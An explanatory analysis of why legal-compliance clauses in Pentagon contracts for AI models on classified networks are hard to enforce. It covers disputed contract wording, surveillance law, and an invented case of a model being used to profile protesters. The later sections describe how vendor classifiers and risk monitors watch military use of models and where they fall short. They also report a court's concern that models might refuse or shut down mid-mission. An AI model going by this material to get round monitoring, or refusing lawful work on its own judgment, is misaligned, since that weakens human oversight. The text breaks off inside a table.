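# Why legal-compliance clauses in AI contracts are hard to enforce when government use is classified

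## What do the clauses promise, and what does classification change?

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) pays private companies for access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The military runs some of these models on classified networks, which carry work such as intelligence analysis, mission planning and weapons targeting. Since early 2026, contracts for this work have generally allowed any lawful use. Where they limit surveillance or weapons, they do so largely by referring to existing laws and policies. Such a term is a compliance-based clause. A use restriction instead forbids a named use whether or not the law allows it.

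With either kind of term, the government makes a promise to a company, and someone has to notice if the government breaks it. Classification makes a breach hard to notice because the government controls who may see what happens on a classified network. The government also holds most of the evidence a court would need and is the first to decide what the law permits.

### How "any lawful use" became the standard

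In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four AI developers: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic was the first on classified networks, and it supplied its models under a usage policy, a list of what customers may not do. The military version was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

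Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave procurement officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo also set up a monthly board with authority to waive requirements not imposed by statute, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. This matters for any contract term that relies on Pentagon policy, because the Pentagon can change that policy.

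Talks with Anthropic collapsed on 27 February, and the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day, and Google followed in April. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies that had agreed to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement mentions no other limit. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the classified work that had run on Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's two restrictions applied only to the shrinking share of that work still on its models.

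### The published terms

OpenAI has published more of its contract language than any other company. It posted the core terms on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two sentences on 2 March. Here is an outline of the published terms.

| Subject | What the Pentagon agreed to | Law or policy the term points to |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | Use "for all lawful purposes", in line with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | Applicable law |
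| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control"; systems undergo testing before deployment | Law, regulation and policy, including DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a human's approval | The same authorities |
| Private information in intelligence work | Handling will comply with the listed authorities; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches), National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333, Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose |
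| Domestic law enforcement | None, except as the law permits | Posse Comitatus Act (which limits military enforcement of civilian law) and other law |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans; the Pentagon "understands" this to bar deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data | Applicable laws, including the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA |

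The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs much of the national security surveillance connected to the United States. The government generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to wiretap someone inside the country for foreign intelligence. The court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government.

Section 702 of that act lets agencies compel US communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) says this also captures Americans' messages "incidentally", a word it puts in quotation marks. The authority lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on renewal, but the executive branch may keep operating under existing court orders for up to a year after they were issued, reportedly in March, according to the Congressional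 Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*.

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence collection that falls outside FISA, including most collection abroad. No court approves that collection in advance; agencies follow procedures that their own heads issue and the attorney general approves.

Nearly every limit in OpenAI's February terms depends on one of these authorities. The weapons term, for instance, applies only where another rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed that rule, the term would no longer apply, unless the contract still bound the Pentagon to the old version. OpenAI says it would, because the agreement refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today".

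The March sentences come closer to a use restriction. Agencies can often buy location records lawfully, and the Pentagon accepted a limit that names purchased data. But the first of the two sentences opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and people disagree about how far those words narrow the ban. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI paraphrased that assurance and published no contract text for it.

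Anthropic's two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, did not depend on what the law allowed. If Congress authorised mass surveillance, a military customer who used Claude for it would still breach Anthropic's policy. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches is who interprets the limits. In her reading, Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that the vendor could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits that the Pentagon interprets in the first instance.

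Google's terms are known only from a report in The Information, which relied on a single source and which Reuters summarized in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". Both sides accept that the system is "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and that the government "should not" use it in those ways. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety systems. Contracts that permit any lawful use can therefore leave vendors with very different amounts of control.

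### The case for each kind of clause

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic authority. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, argued in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that no single private company should control the rules of the US military. If the military used the technology unlawfully, he said, "that's on us." Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, President Donald Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Commanders who rely on a model also do not want the vendor to switch it off during a mission, and Tillipman thinks OpenAI's structure appealed to the government because it removed that risk.

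Michael also argued that a ban would be redundant because law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared, and "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". The Pentagon offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing, but it would not promise a company in writing to give up a capability it might one day need against an adversary such as China. Anthropic replied that the offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

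The argument from democratic authority is the stronger of the two, and some critics of the Pentagon accept much of it. Tillipman objects to settling surveillance and weapons policy in bilateral deals because such deals lack the public deliberation behind a statute, and that objection applies to Anthropic's restrictions as well as OpenAI's clause. The redundancy argument is weaker. If the law really barred everything Anthropic wanted to bar, a flat prohibition would not have blocked any lawful mission. It would, however, have ended the Pentagon's position as sole judge of whether a mission was allowed, and Hegseth's remark about a veto suggests that the Pentagon most wanted to keep that position.

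Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable model can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and do so for very large numbers of people at once. In Amodei's view, such surveillance is legal, to the extent it is, only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. A contract clause that allows whatever the law allows would have the same gap.

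Amodei based his argument about weapons on engineering. He said today's models are too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human involved, and that their developer is well placed to know how they fail. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help move the work to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

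OpenAI claimed that it shared both of Anthropic's limits and protected them better. It argued that a usage policy alone is weak protection. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, never on devices in the field where they might steer a weapon. It would also keep control of its "safety stack", the filters and classifiers that screen what a model is asked and what it produces. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved, and the contract and existing law would provide further protection.

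The court record lends some support to OpenAI's criticism of usage policies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. But OpenAI's safeguards may conflict with its own contract, which allows all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks what happens when the safety stack blocks a lawful request, since under the contract the military seems entitled to proceed. Hegseth's memo suggests how the Pentagon would answer. A technical safeguard may well stop a misuse that a contract term would only penalize later, but the company then risks a dispute it could lose.

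### How classification works

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out the basic system for classifying information. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do to national security. To see it, a person must have a security clearance, which normally follows a background investigation, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They must also have a "need to know", meaning their official work requires that particular information.

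The need-to-know rule limits what even cleared employees of AI companies can learn. A clearance makes someone eligible to receive secrets but does not entitle them to any particular one. An engineer cleared to keep a model running has no general right to read what analysts type into it. A cleared chief executive cannot ask for a briefing on a mission merely because the company's product was used in it. Companies are also vetted. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, which allowed it to support classified projects but did not give the whole company access to them.

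Classified work also runs on networks kept apart from the public internet. The agreements of May 2026 cover two cloud environments: Impact Level 6, which handles information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, a label officials use for more sensitive material. When a business uses a model over the internet, its requests usually pass through servers the vendor runs, and the vendor can check them for abuse. On a classified network, the records of use stay inside, where only cleared people can examine them, and nothing leaves without the government's approval.

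Under the Espionage Act, a person who passes national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offence. The act contains no exception for disclosures that expose illegal conduct. Even without prosecution, an employee can lose their security clearance and, as a result, their job. Someone who sees a breach may report it through approved channels, chiefly the intelligence committees of Congress or an inspector general (IG), an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it. They may not describe the classified details to the company's uncleared lawyers, to a reporter, or to the people the model helped to watch.

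Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. But an outsider who does not know that a record exists cannot invoke the rule.

Parts of the contracts are secret, as well as the missions. When the government released papers from the AI deals after a lawsuit, it blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), Senator Warren's office protested that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the substance of the agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. OpenAI says its publicly announced limits are in the signed agreement, but outside readers can check that only against the excerpts the company chose to publish.

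### Two routes to enforcement

On the contract route, the company acts against the government, and might complain, withdraw its service or sue. OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate its agreement if the government breached it, "as with any contract". The company's options depend largely on the type of agreement. Under the ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep performing during a dispute and seek money afterwards. But many of the AI deals appear to be other transaction agreements (OTs), which are defence agreements outside those rules. Their remedies are mostly whatever the parties negotiated. OpenAI has not said which form its agreement takes.

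There may also be another company between the model developer and the government. A prime contractor holds the government contract and may build someone else's model into its own product, as the data analytics firm Palantir does with its Maven Smart System. Claude reached classified users through Maven, and Vincent reports that OpenAI's and xAI's models now run there. The terms governing use in the field may then be in the developer's agreement with Palantir, to which the government is not a party.

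Public law, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and the executive orders on intelligence, binds the government regardless of what it has agreed with a vendor. A person who may have been watched can sue, but must first establish standing by showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The government can then invoke the state secrets privilege to exclude evidence on the ground that disclosing it would endanger national security. An inspector general, Congress or, for surveillance it supervises, the FISC can act without a lawsuit from the person affected.

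Under a pure compliance-based clause, a company alleging breach must usually show that the government violated some law or policy. A surveillance victim suing the government would have to show much the same thing. The government can breach a use restriction, however, while obeying every law. A public-law challenge would then fail, and only the company would have a claim, because a person under surveillance is not a party to the contract and ordinarily could not sue to enforce it.

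### An invented example

This case is invented, but its main elements are real. Several thousand people protest outside an army base in an American city. An analyst at a military command, whose job is to warn of threats to bases, works on a Secret-level network that holds phone location records the Pentagon bought from a data broker. The analyst opens a language model inside a prime contractor's platform and first asks it to list the phones that were near the base that afternoon and work out where each one is kept overnight. The analyst then asks it to match those addresses to names in other purchased files and write a page on each American it identifies, including their workplace, place of worship and any earlier protests.

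Nobody has intercepted a call or asked a judge for a warrant. A lawyer at the command has advised that the government may analyse data it has lawfully bought. The analyst does not work for the National Security Agency or any other intelligence agency, so the assurance OpenAI reported about those agencies would not settle the matter. A supervisor marks the profiles Secret and files them.

Under Anthropic's restriction, the question would be whether a few thousand profiles amount to mass surveillance. Under OpenAI's February terms, the first question would be whether the analyst broke any law, and under its March terms, whether this was "deliberate tracking" of Americans. Only someone who knows about the profiles can raise these questions. The analyst, the supervisor and the lawyer know what happened, and a cleared administrator at the prime contractor might find it in the platform's logs.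 The company that built the model may not know, and the protesters do not know that the profiles exist.

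## What counts as a breach when the government decides what is lawful?

The profiles of the protesters breach OpenAI's contract only if one of its terms forbids them. Even if a witness came forward and nobody disputed what the analyst did, OpenAI and the Pentagon could still disagree about whether it breached the contract, because the contract relies on words that the published text does not define. A lawyer can read most of these words narrowly, so that they forbid little, or broadly, so that they forbid much more. Without an agreed reading, a company cannot say what it would have to prove.

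### The disputed phrases

The March ban on domestic surveillance opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". On the narrow reading, those words are a condition, and the Pentagon gives up only surveillance that is already illegal. The command's lawyer has advised that analysing purchased data is lawful, so the analyst's work breaches the ban only if the lawyer is wrong. On the broad reading, the words only state that the ban agrees with the law, so the ban also covers lawful surveillance and would forbid the profiles whatever the lawyer thought.

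Tillipman considers both readings possible but thinks the narrow one, under which the ban covers only illegal surveillance, fits better with a deal that leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. A decent argument for the broader reading is that courts generally avoid interpreting a contract in a way that leaves one of its sentences without effect. The second March sentence names purchased data, which the Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy, so the narrow reading would leave that sentence with very little effect.

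Tillipman asks whether the word "intentionally" limits the ban to tools that officials use on purpose to monitor Americans, or whether the ban also covers a tool that produces information about Americans as a by-product of another task. The command could say that it meant to protect a base and that the Americans just turned up in the results. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card". On the broad reading, the ban applies if the analyst knew the results would concern Americans, which was close to certain in an American city. The narrow reading is plausible for the analyst's first request, a list of phones near the base, but hard to defend for the second, which asked for a page on each American by name.

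The word "intentionally" matters more when the military buys data in bulk. Laperruque (2026) recounts in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that U.S. Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentionally" tracking any of them.

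Whether the model performed "domestic surveillance" at all depends on when surveillance happens. According to Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, the government has long maintained that the word covers only the collection of data. When the FBI searches messages it already holds for an American's name, the government does not count the search as surveillance. On that reading the surveillance, if there was any, ended when the broker delivered the phone records, before the analyst opened the model. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

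The broad reading gives "surveillance" its everyday meaning, so working out where several thousand protesters sleep counts regardless of who gathered the data. The text gives this reading some support, because the second March sentence covers the "use" of purchased information as well as its procurement, and adds "tracking" and "monitoring", which the laws listed in the contract do not generally define.

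Pentagon lawyers have given ordinary words unusual meanings before. A Defense Intelligence Agency handbook that The Intercept (2014) published warned employees that common definitions could mislead them. Under the rules it explained, information that an employee had received counted as "collected" only once the employee took some step that showed an intent to use or keep it. The Pentagon replaced those rules with a manual, *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2016), but a company that relies on a word's everyday meaning still risks being misled.

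The February terms forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Nearly every official activity is constrained in some way. The analyst had an assigned mission, a lawyer's advice and a supervisor, which may be enough to make the monitoring "constrained" on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, there must be a limit on whom the government may watch and why, such as a reason to suspect a particular person. The analyst had no such reason for any of the several thousand people in the crowd, so the profiles would be a breach.

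"Private information" could mean information that the public cannot get, which would exclude records on sale to anyone and therefore everything the analyst used. It could also mean information that reveals someone's private life, which plainly includes where they sleep and worship. The drafting slightly favours the first meaning. When the parties addressed purchased data in March, they used a different phrase, "personal or identifiable information", perhaps because "private" did not clearly cover such data.

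The analyst's work might also violate the February requirement that intelligence activities comply with applicable Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". A protest by Americans at an American base does not obviously provide such a purpose. But the command could classify the work as base security rather than intelligence, and then the requirement would not apply.

### What the law already allows

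OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear in negotiations that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. The Pentagon can hold that view and still lawfully do things that most people would call mass surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, gives a rough account of the distinction. It says agencies may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but may keep what they gather "incidentally" while looking for foreigners and later search it for a particular American. According to the post, the government uses the term "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching such a database en masse, and does not apply it to building the database.

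The incidental share can be large. Laperruque estimates that Section 702 sweeps in the communications of thousands, and potentially millions, of Americans. He also lists programs under Executive Order 12333, such as CO-TRAVELER and Dishfire, that collected data on millions of people. For about a decade, the NSA also gathered records of Americans' phone calls nationwide under a reading of FISA that the secret court had accepted. Each program had the kind of legal authority that OpenAI's contract cites as a safeguard.

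Purchased data is the case closest to that of the protesters. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in the 1970s, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a company, such as bank slips or the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records held by a phone carrier. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. Police in Virginia had made Google identify the phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union, which is almost the same search as the analyst's first request. The court held that obtaining even two hours of such data was a Fourth Amendment search. It observed that location records let officials look back at any place that interests them, "whether a crime scene or a protest march or even a private home".

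In both cases, though, the government forced a company to hand over the records rather than buying them. JURIST's *US senator releases letter alleging NSA buys personal data without warrant* (2024) quotes a letter setting out the government's position. In it, Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, said he knew of no law or ruling, including *Carpenter*, that required a court order for information "equally available for purchase to foreign adversaries, U.S. companies, and private persons". According to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, courts have still not directly decided whether buying location data differs from forcing a company to hand it over.

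Moultrie's point has some force as policy, since it seems odd to deny American commanders what a Chinese firm can buy. It is weaker as a reading of the Constitution, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not foreign firms. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that *Chatrie* has laid the foundation for ending the practice. The court protected phone users because they do not really choose to share their movements, and it makes little difference to them whether the government buys the data or demands it. This seems right, but it does not make the analyst's conduct clearly unlawful today. Laperruque and Ringrose themselves expect agencies to turn to other arguments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for instance, has claimed that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern when it comes with an advertising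 ID instead of a phone number, although analysts can often work out whose phone it is. Even if the analyst's conduct counts as a search, it need only be "reasonable", as Lawfare points out, so the Pentagon could argue that protecting a base justified it.

A panel that reported to the director of national intelligence in January 2022 found that purchased data covers nearly everyone. The panel wrote that the government could previously have learned such sensitive things only by targeting a person, if at all, according to The Washington Times (2023). In its report, which the government partly declassified in June 2023, the panel warned that such data could expand government power to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions", in a passage CBS News quoted. The agencies did not know how much data they were buying or how they were using it, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially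 Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023).

The NSA has admitted to buying records of Americans' internet use. Its director wrote in December 2023 that these included data on "wholly domestic internet communications", but not their content, and that the agency did not buy Americans' phone locations (KEYT). The NSA told Reuters that it used the data sparingly and took steps to limit what it gathered on Americans (*US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows*, 2024). The public learned of the purchases only because Senator Ron Wyden (2024) spent nearly three years getting the information released. Although it was unclassified, the Pentagon refused to clear it for publication until Wyden held up the confirmation of a new NSA director.

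Wyden also argues that much of this data was sold unlawfully. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against X-Mode, a broker whose location data had reached the US military through contractors. Wyden said the commission treated such sales as illegal unless the phone's owner had knowingly agreed to them, and that he knew of no company that gave people the necessary warning. The Pentagon may therefore have bought the protesters' records from someone who had no right to sell them. It is also unclear whether that would make the analyst's use of them unlawful.

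OpenAI and the Pentagon have described this area of law differently. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, was asked on social media whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale. Mulligan replied that "the Pentagon has no legal authority to do this", The Intercept reported. If that were true, the February terms alone would forbid what the analyst did. In the letter, Moultrie takes nearly the opposite view.

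### Who decides what the law means

In practice, an agency's own lawyers are the first to interpret the law. The Pentagon told Wyden that the DIA's lawyers had approved the agency's warrantless purchases of Americans' location data. The 2022 panel found that the intelligence agencies had no common position on what *Carpenter* meant for such purchases, so the answer could differ from one agency to another. Analysts who follow their agency's legal advice will reasonably believe the work is lawful.

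Harder legal questions can go to the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office that advises the White House and the agencies. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Nobody argues the opposing side before the office, and it withholds some of its opinions, so an opinion can operate as law inside the government without the public knowing it exists.

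The best-known examples date from the years after the September 2001 attacks, when the office advised that the president had inherent power to authorise the bulk collection of phone and internet records, including Americans' records, without warrants. The program so alarmed Justice Department officials that many threatened to resign, according to Astral Codex Ten. The government later revoked the memos as unsound, but Laperruque notes that officials treated them as law for years. If a contract for "all lawful purposes" had existed in 2002, the government would have said that the contract allowed a model to sort through those records.

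Such an opinion does not bind a judge, so OpenAI could persuade a court that the government had misread the law and therefore broken the contract. But OpenAI would first have to learn that the government was relying on the opinion.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, but it may not need to. Directive 3000.09 says that autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten points out that the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can change with the weapon and the setting. A company alleging a breach of the directive would have to show that a level of judgment was inappropriate even though the Pentagon had decided it was appropriate. The 2016 manual on intelligence about Americans is somewhat harder to change because the attorney general must approve such procedures, but the attorney general is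 also part of the executive branch.

### Does the contract freeze the law at signing?

OpenAI says that later changes to the rules would not loosen the limits in its contract, and Mulligan has said that the company intended "all lawful use" to mean uses that were lawful when the contract was signed.

The contract could be read as referring to the law as it stood at signing. Parties to a contract can adopt a fixed version of an outside document, and OpenAI's terms do so at least once, citing Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. If both sides said in negotiations that they meant the law at signing, a court might consider that when interpreting an ambiguous term. OpenAI has also read the whole contract, which its critics have not.

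Beyond that one date, the published excerpts give little support to the claim that the contract fixes the law as it stood at signing. The date appears in a sentence about testing weapons systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times since. The opening permission refers to "applicable law", also undated, and on the Astral Codex Ten post's reading, the later terms do not automatically override it. A lawyer consulted for the post agreed that it would be highly unusual to read the contract as meaning the law at signing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that nothing OpenAI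 had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. A court might also reason that the drafters could have dated the other references, since they dated one.

Tillipman is more cautious. She says the public cannot judge how the contract's freeze on the law works without the full agreement, though she does not deny that the freeze exists. The unpublished text might fix the version of every law and policy it cites, or let later directives prevail. It might say which term takes precedence when two conflict. It might also state, as many contracts do, that the written text is the entire agreement, which would make Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended much less useful in court.

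OpenAI signed in February, and in June the Supreme Court strengthened the protection of location data in *Chatrie*. Strictly freezing the law as of signing would hold the Pentagon only to the weaker protection recognized in February. OpenAI presumably wants the law at signing to be a minimum, with any later protections added. That is sensible, but it requires "law" to mean both the law at signing and the current law, and no published sentence provides for that.

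Freezing the law as of February 2026 would be most useful against a rewritten directive, because the directive's text would change. It would do much less against a new interpretation. Tillipman writes that agreement about what these laws require "lasts exactly as long as the government's interpretation does not shift". The Office of Legal Counsel could issue a new opinion on a statute Congress had not changed, and the Pentagon could truthfully say it was still following the law of February 2026.

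### How much the March additions change

OpenAI can fairly reply that the March additions explicitly cover purchased data, the hardest case. The second March sentence is the only published term on surveillance in which the Pentagon commits itself to an interpretation, and its lawyers would find it awkward to argue later that the ban meant something else. In the hypothetical case, OpenAI would have a credible claim because the analyst deliberately used purchased records to find out where Americans live and worship. That claim would not depend on a court deciding that such purchases need a warrant. Read this way, the March additions are a use restriction, and they may go further than Anthropic's because they do not require the surveillance to be "mass".

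The Pentagon would have several defences, and it might need only one to succeed. It could argue that the ban covers only illegal surveillance, that the analyst's purpose was to protect the base, or that studying data already in hand is not surveillance. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI may understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. That might help explain why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it had refused from Anthropic. On balance, the March additions narrow the gap on paper and give OpenAI an argument that the February terms did not.

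The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is harder to assess. Laperruque calls it meaningful because those agencies buy a lot of data and have the widest surveillance powers. But he asks whether their staff could use the model through a joint task force or have another part of the Pentagon run requests for them. Carson doubts that the contract contains the exclusion at all. Mulligan has said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards existed.

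Nolan reports that Mulligan also told a colleague the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Title 10 governs military operations, which can look much like Title 50 work. The DIA does both kinds of work, so excluding Title 50 work would not necessarily stop it from analysing purchased data to support a military operation. An exclusion limited to intelligence agencies also would not cover Special Operations Command, the combat command that bought the prayer-app data.

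## Can the company see how its model is used?

OpenAI might have a credible claim over the protesters' profiles, but it would first have to learn that the profiles existed. What an AI company can observe depends largely on who runs the model. Anthropic handed its models over to the government and government contractors, and a federal court has described how little the company could see after that. OpenAI says it runs its own safety systems in a classified cloud, and most of the public information about those systems comes from OpenAI.

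### A model handed over

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a family of Anthropic models for national security customers, since March 2025. According to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role was limited to providing each model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each model before approving it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. Once a model was in use, Anthropic could not see the prompts users typed, alter the model, or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test and decide whether to install.

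Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov had a weaker monitor, which recorded risk scores for prompts but could not intervene. Anthropic had no access to the scores, so presumably only the government or its contractors could have noticed any that indicated a breach.

A model's training may also lead it to refuse some requests, but the company does not automatically learn of a refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, ran into refusals from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem once it found out. A customer has good reason to complain about a refusal, but no such reason to report that the model helped with something the contract forbids.

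These findings rest largely on declarations by two Anthropic executives. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it partly over Under Secretary Michael's fear that it might "disable its technology" during a military operation. But the government had an equally strong motive to prove that Anthropic could access deployed models, and by the time of the ruling it no longer claimed to have evidence of this. The findings are therefore more reliable than a company's ordinary description of its own product.

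Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington much the same thing, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The court still took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a model can refuse a request mid-mission without anyone at the company intervening.

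Anthropic's two restrictions were clearer than OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic could not check whether its customers followed them. The court meant this when it called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

### A model the vendor helps to run

OpenAI says its arrangement avoids this problem. In its February announcement, it wrote that its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by "running and updating classifiers". A classifier might estimate how likely each request is to involve tracking an American, then block the request or flag it for a person to read. OpenAI also described its cleared safety researchers as "in the loop". *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites media reports that the military is coming to rely more broadly on OpenAI's models, which makes these claims more important.

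Contract documents obtained by The Intercept support OpenAI's promise to send engineers. An amendment dated 27 February provides for engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. They would help personnel install and use the system. The section on system oversight, which might have shown what the engineers are allowed to inspect, is blacked out.

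OpenAI's announcement omits some of the most important details: what the classifiers look for, whether anyone at OpenAI can read a flagged request, and whether the military can overrule a block. "In the loop" could mean that researchers regularly review real requests, or only that they advise on improvements to the model. "Independently" also needs qualification, because OpenAI would be checking the government's conduct on the government's network, using staff whose clearances the government can withdraw.

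Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. The Information published the memo, and the government later cited it in court. But he reportedly wrote it within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic, and he was criticizing a rival's deal. No court has tested his criticism or OpenAI's claims.

The Pentagon appears to have wanted a model that rarely refuses requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company. The government redacted the matching section of the agreement that covers classified networks.

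Tillipman recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason not to flag or block too much. It also has a reason not to look careless, because some users had already boycotted it over the Pentagon deal.

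If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI has more power over a running system than Anthropic had. A company that can update a classifier may be able to change which requests get through from day to day. The Pentagon treated the possibility that Anthropic could interfere in this way as a threat to national security. Perhaps it trusts OpenAI more, or has limited OpenAI's control in ways the published terms do not show.

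The Pentagon has a serious reason to keep vendors from seeing how it uses their models. Anyone who can read the prompts from a military headquarters can learn a good deal about what it is planning, and so can a spy who recruits someone with that access.

### What the prompts would show

Suppose OpenAI's classifiers do screen every request from the analyst in the invented example. The first request, for a list of phones near a base, could just as easily come from an officer investigating an attack on a base abroad. The second is for a page on each American, including their place of worship, and a reasonably good classifier should flag it. But showing a breach could require several facts that the prompts might not contain.

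| Fact that might matter | Would the prompts show it? | Who else would probably know? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst wanted home addresses and places of worship | Yes | The supervisor |
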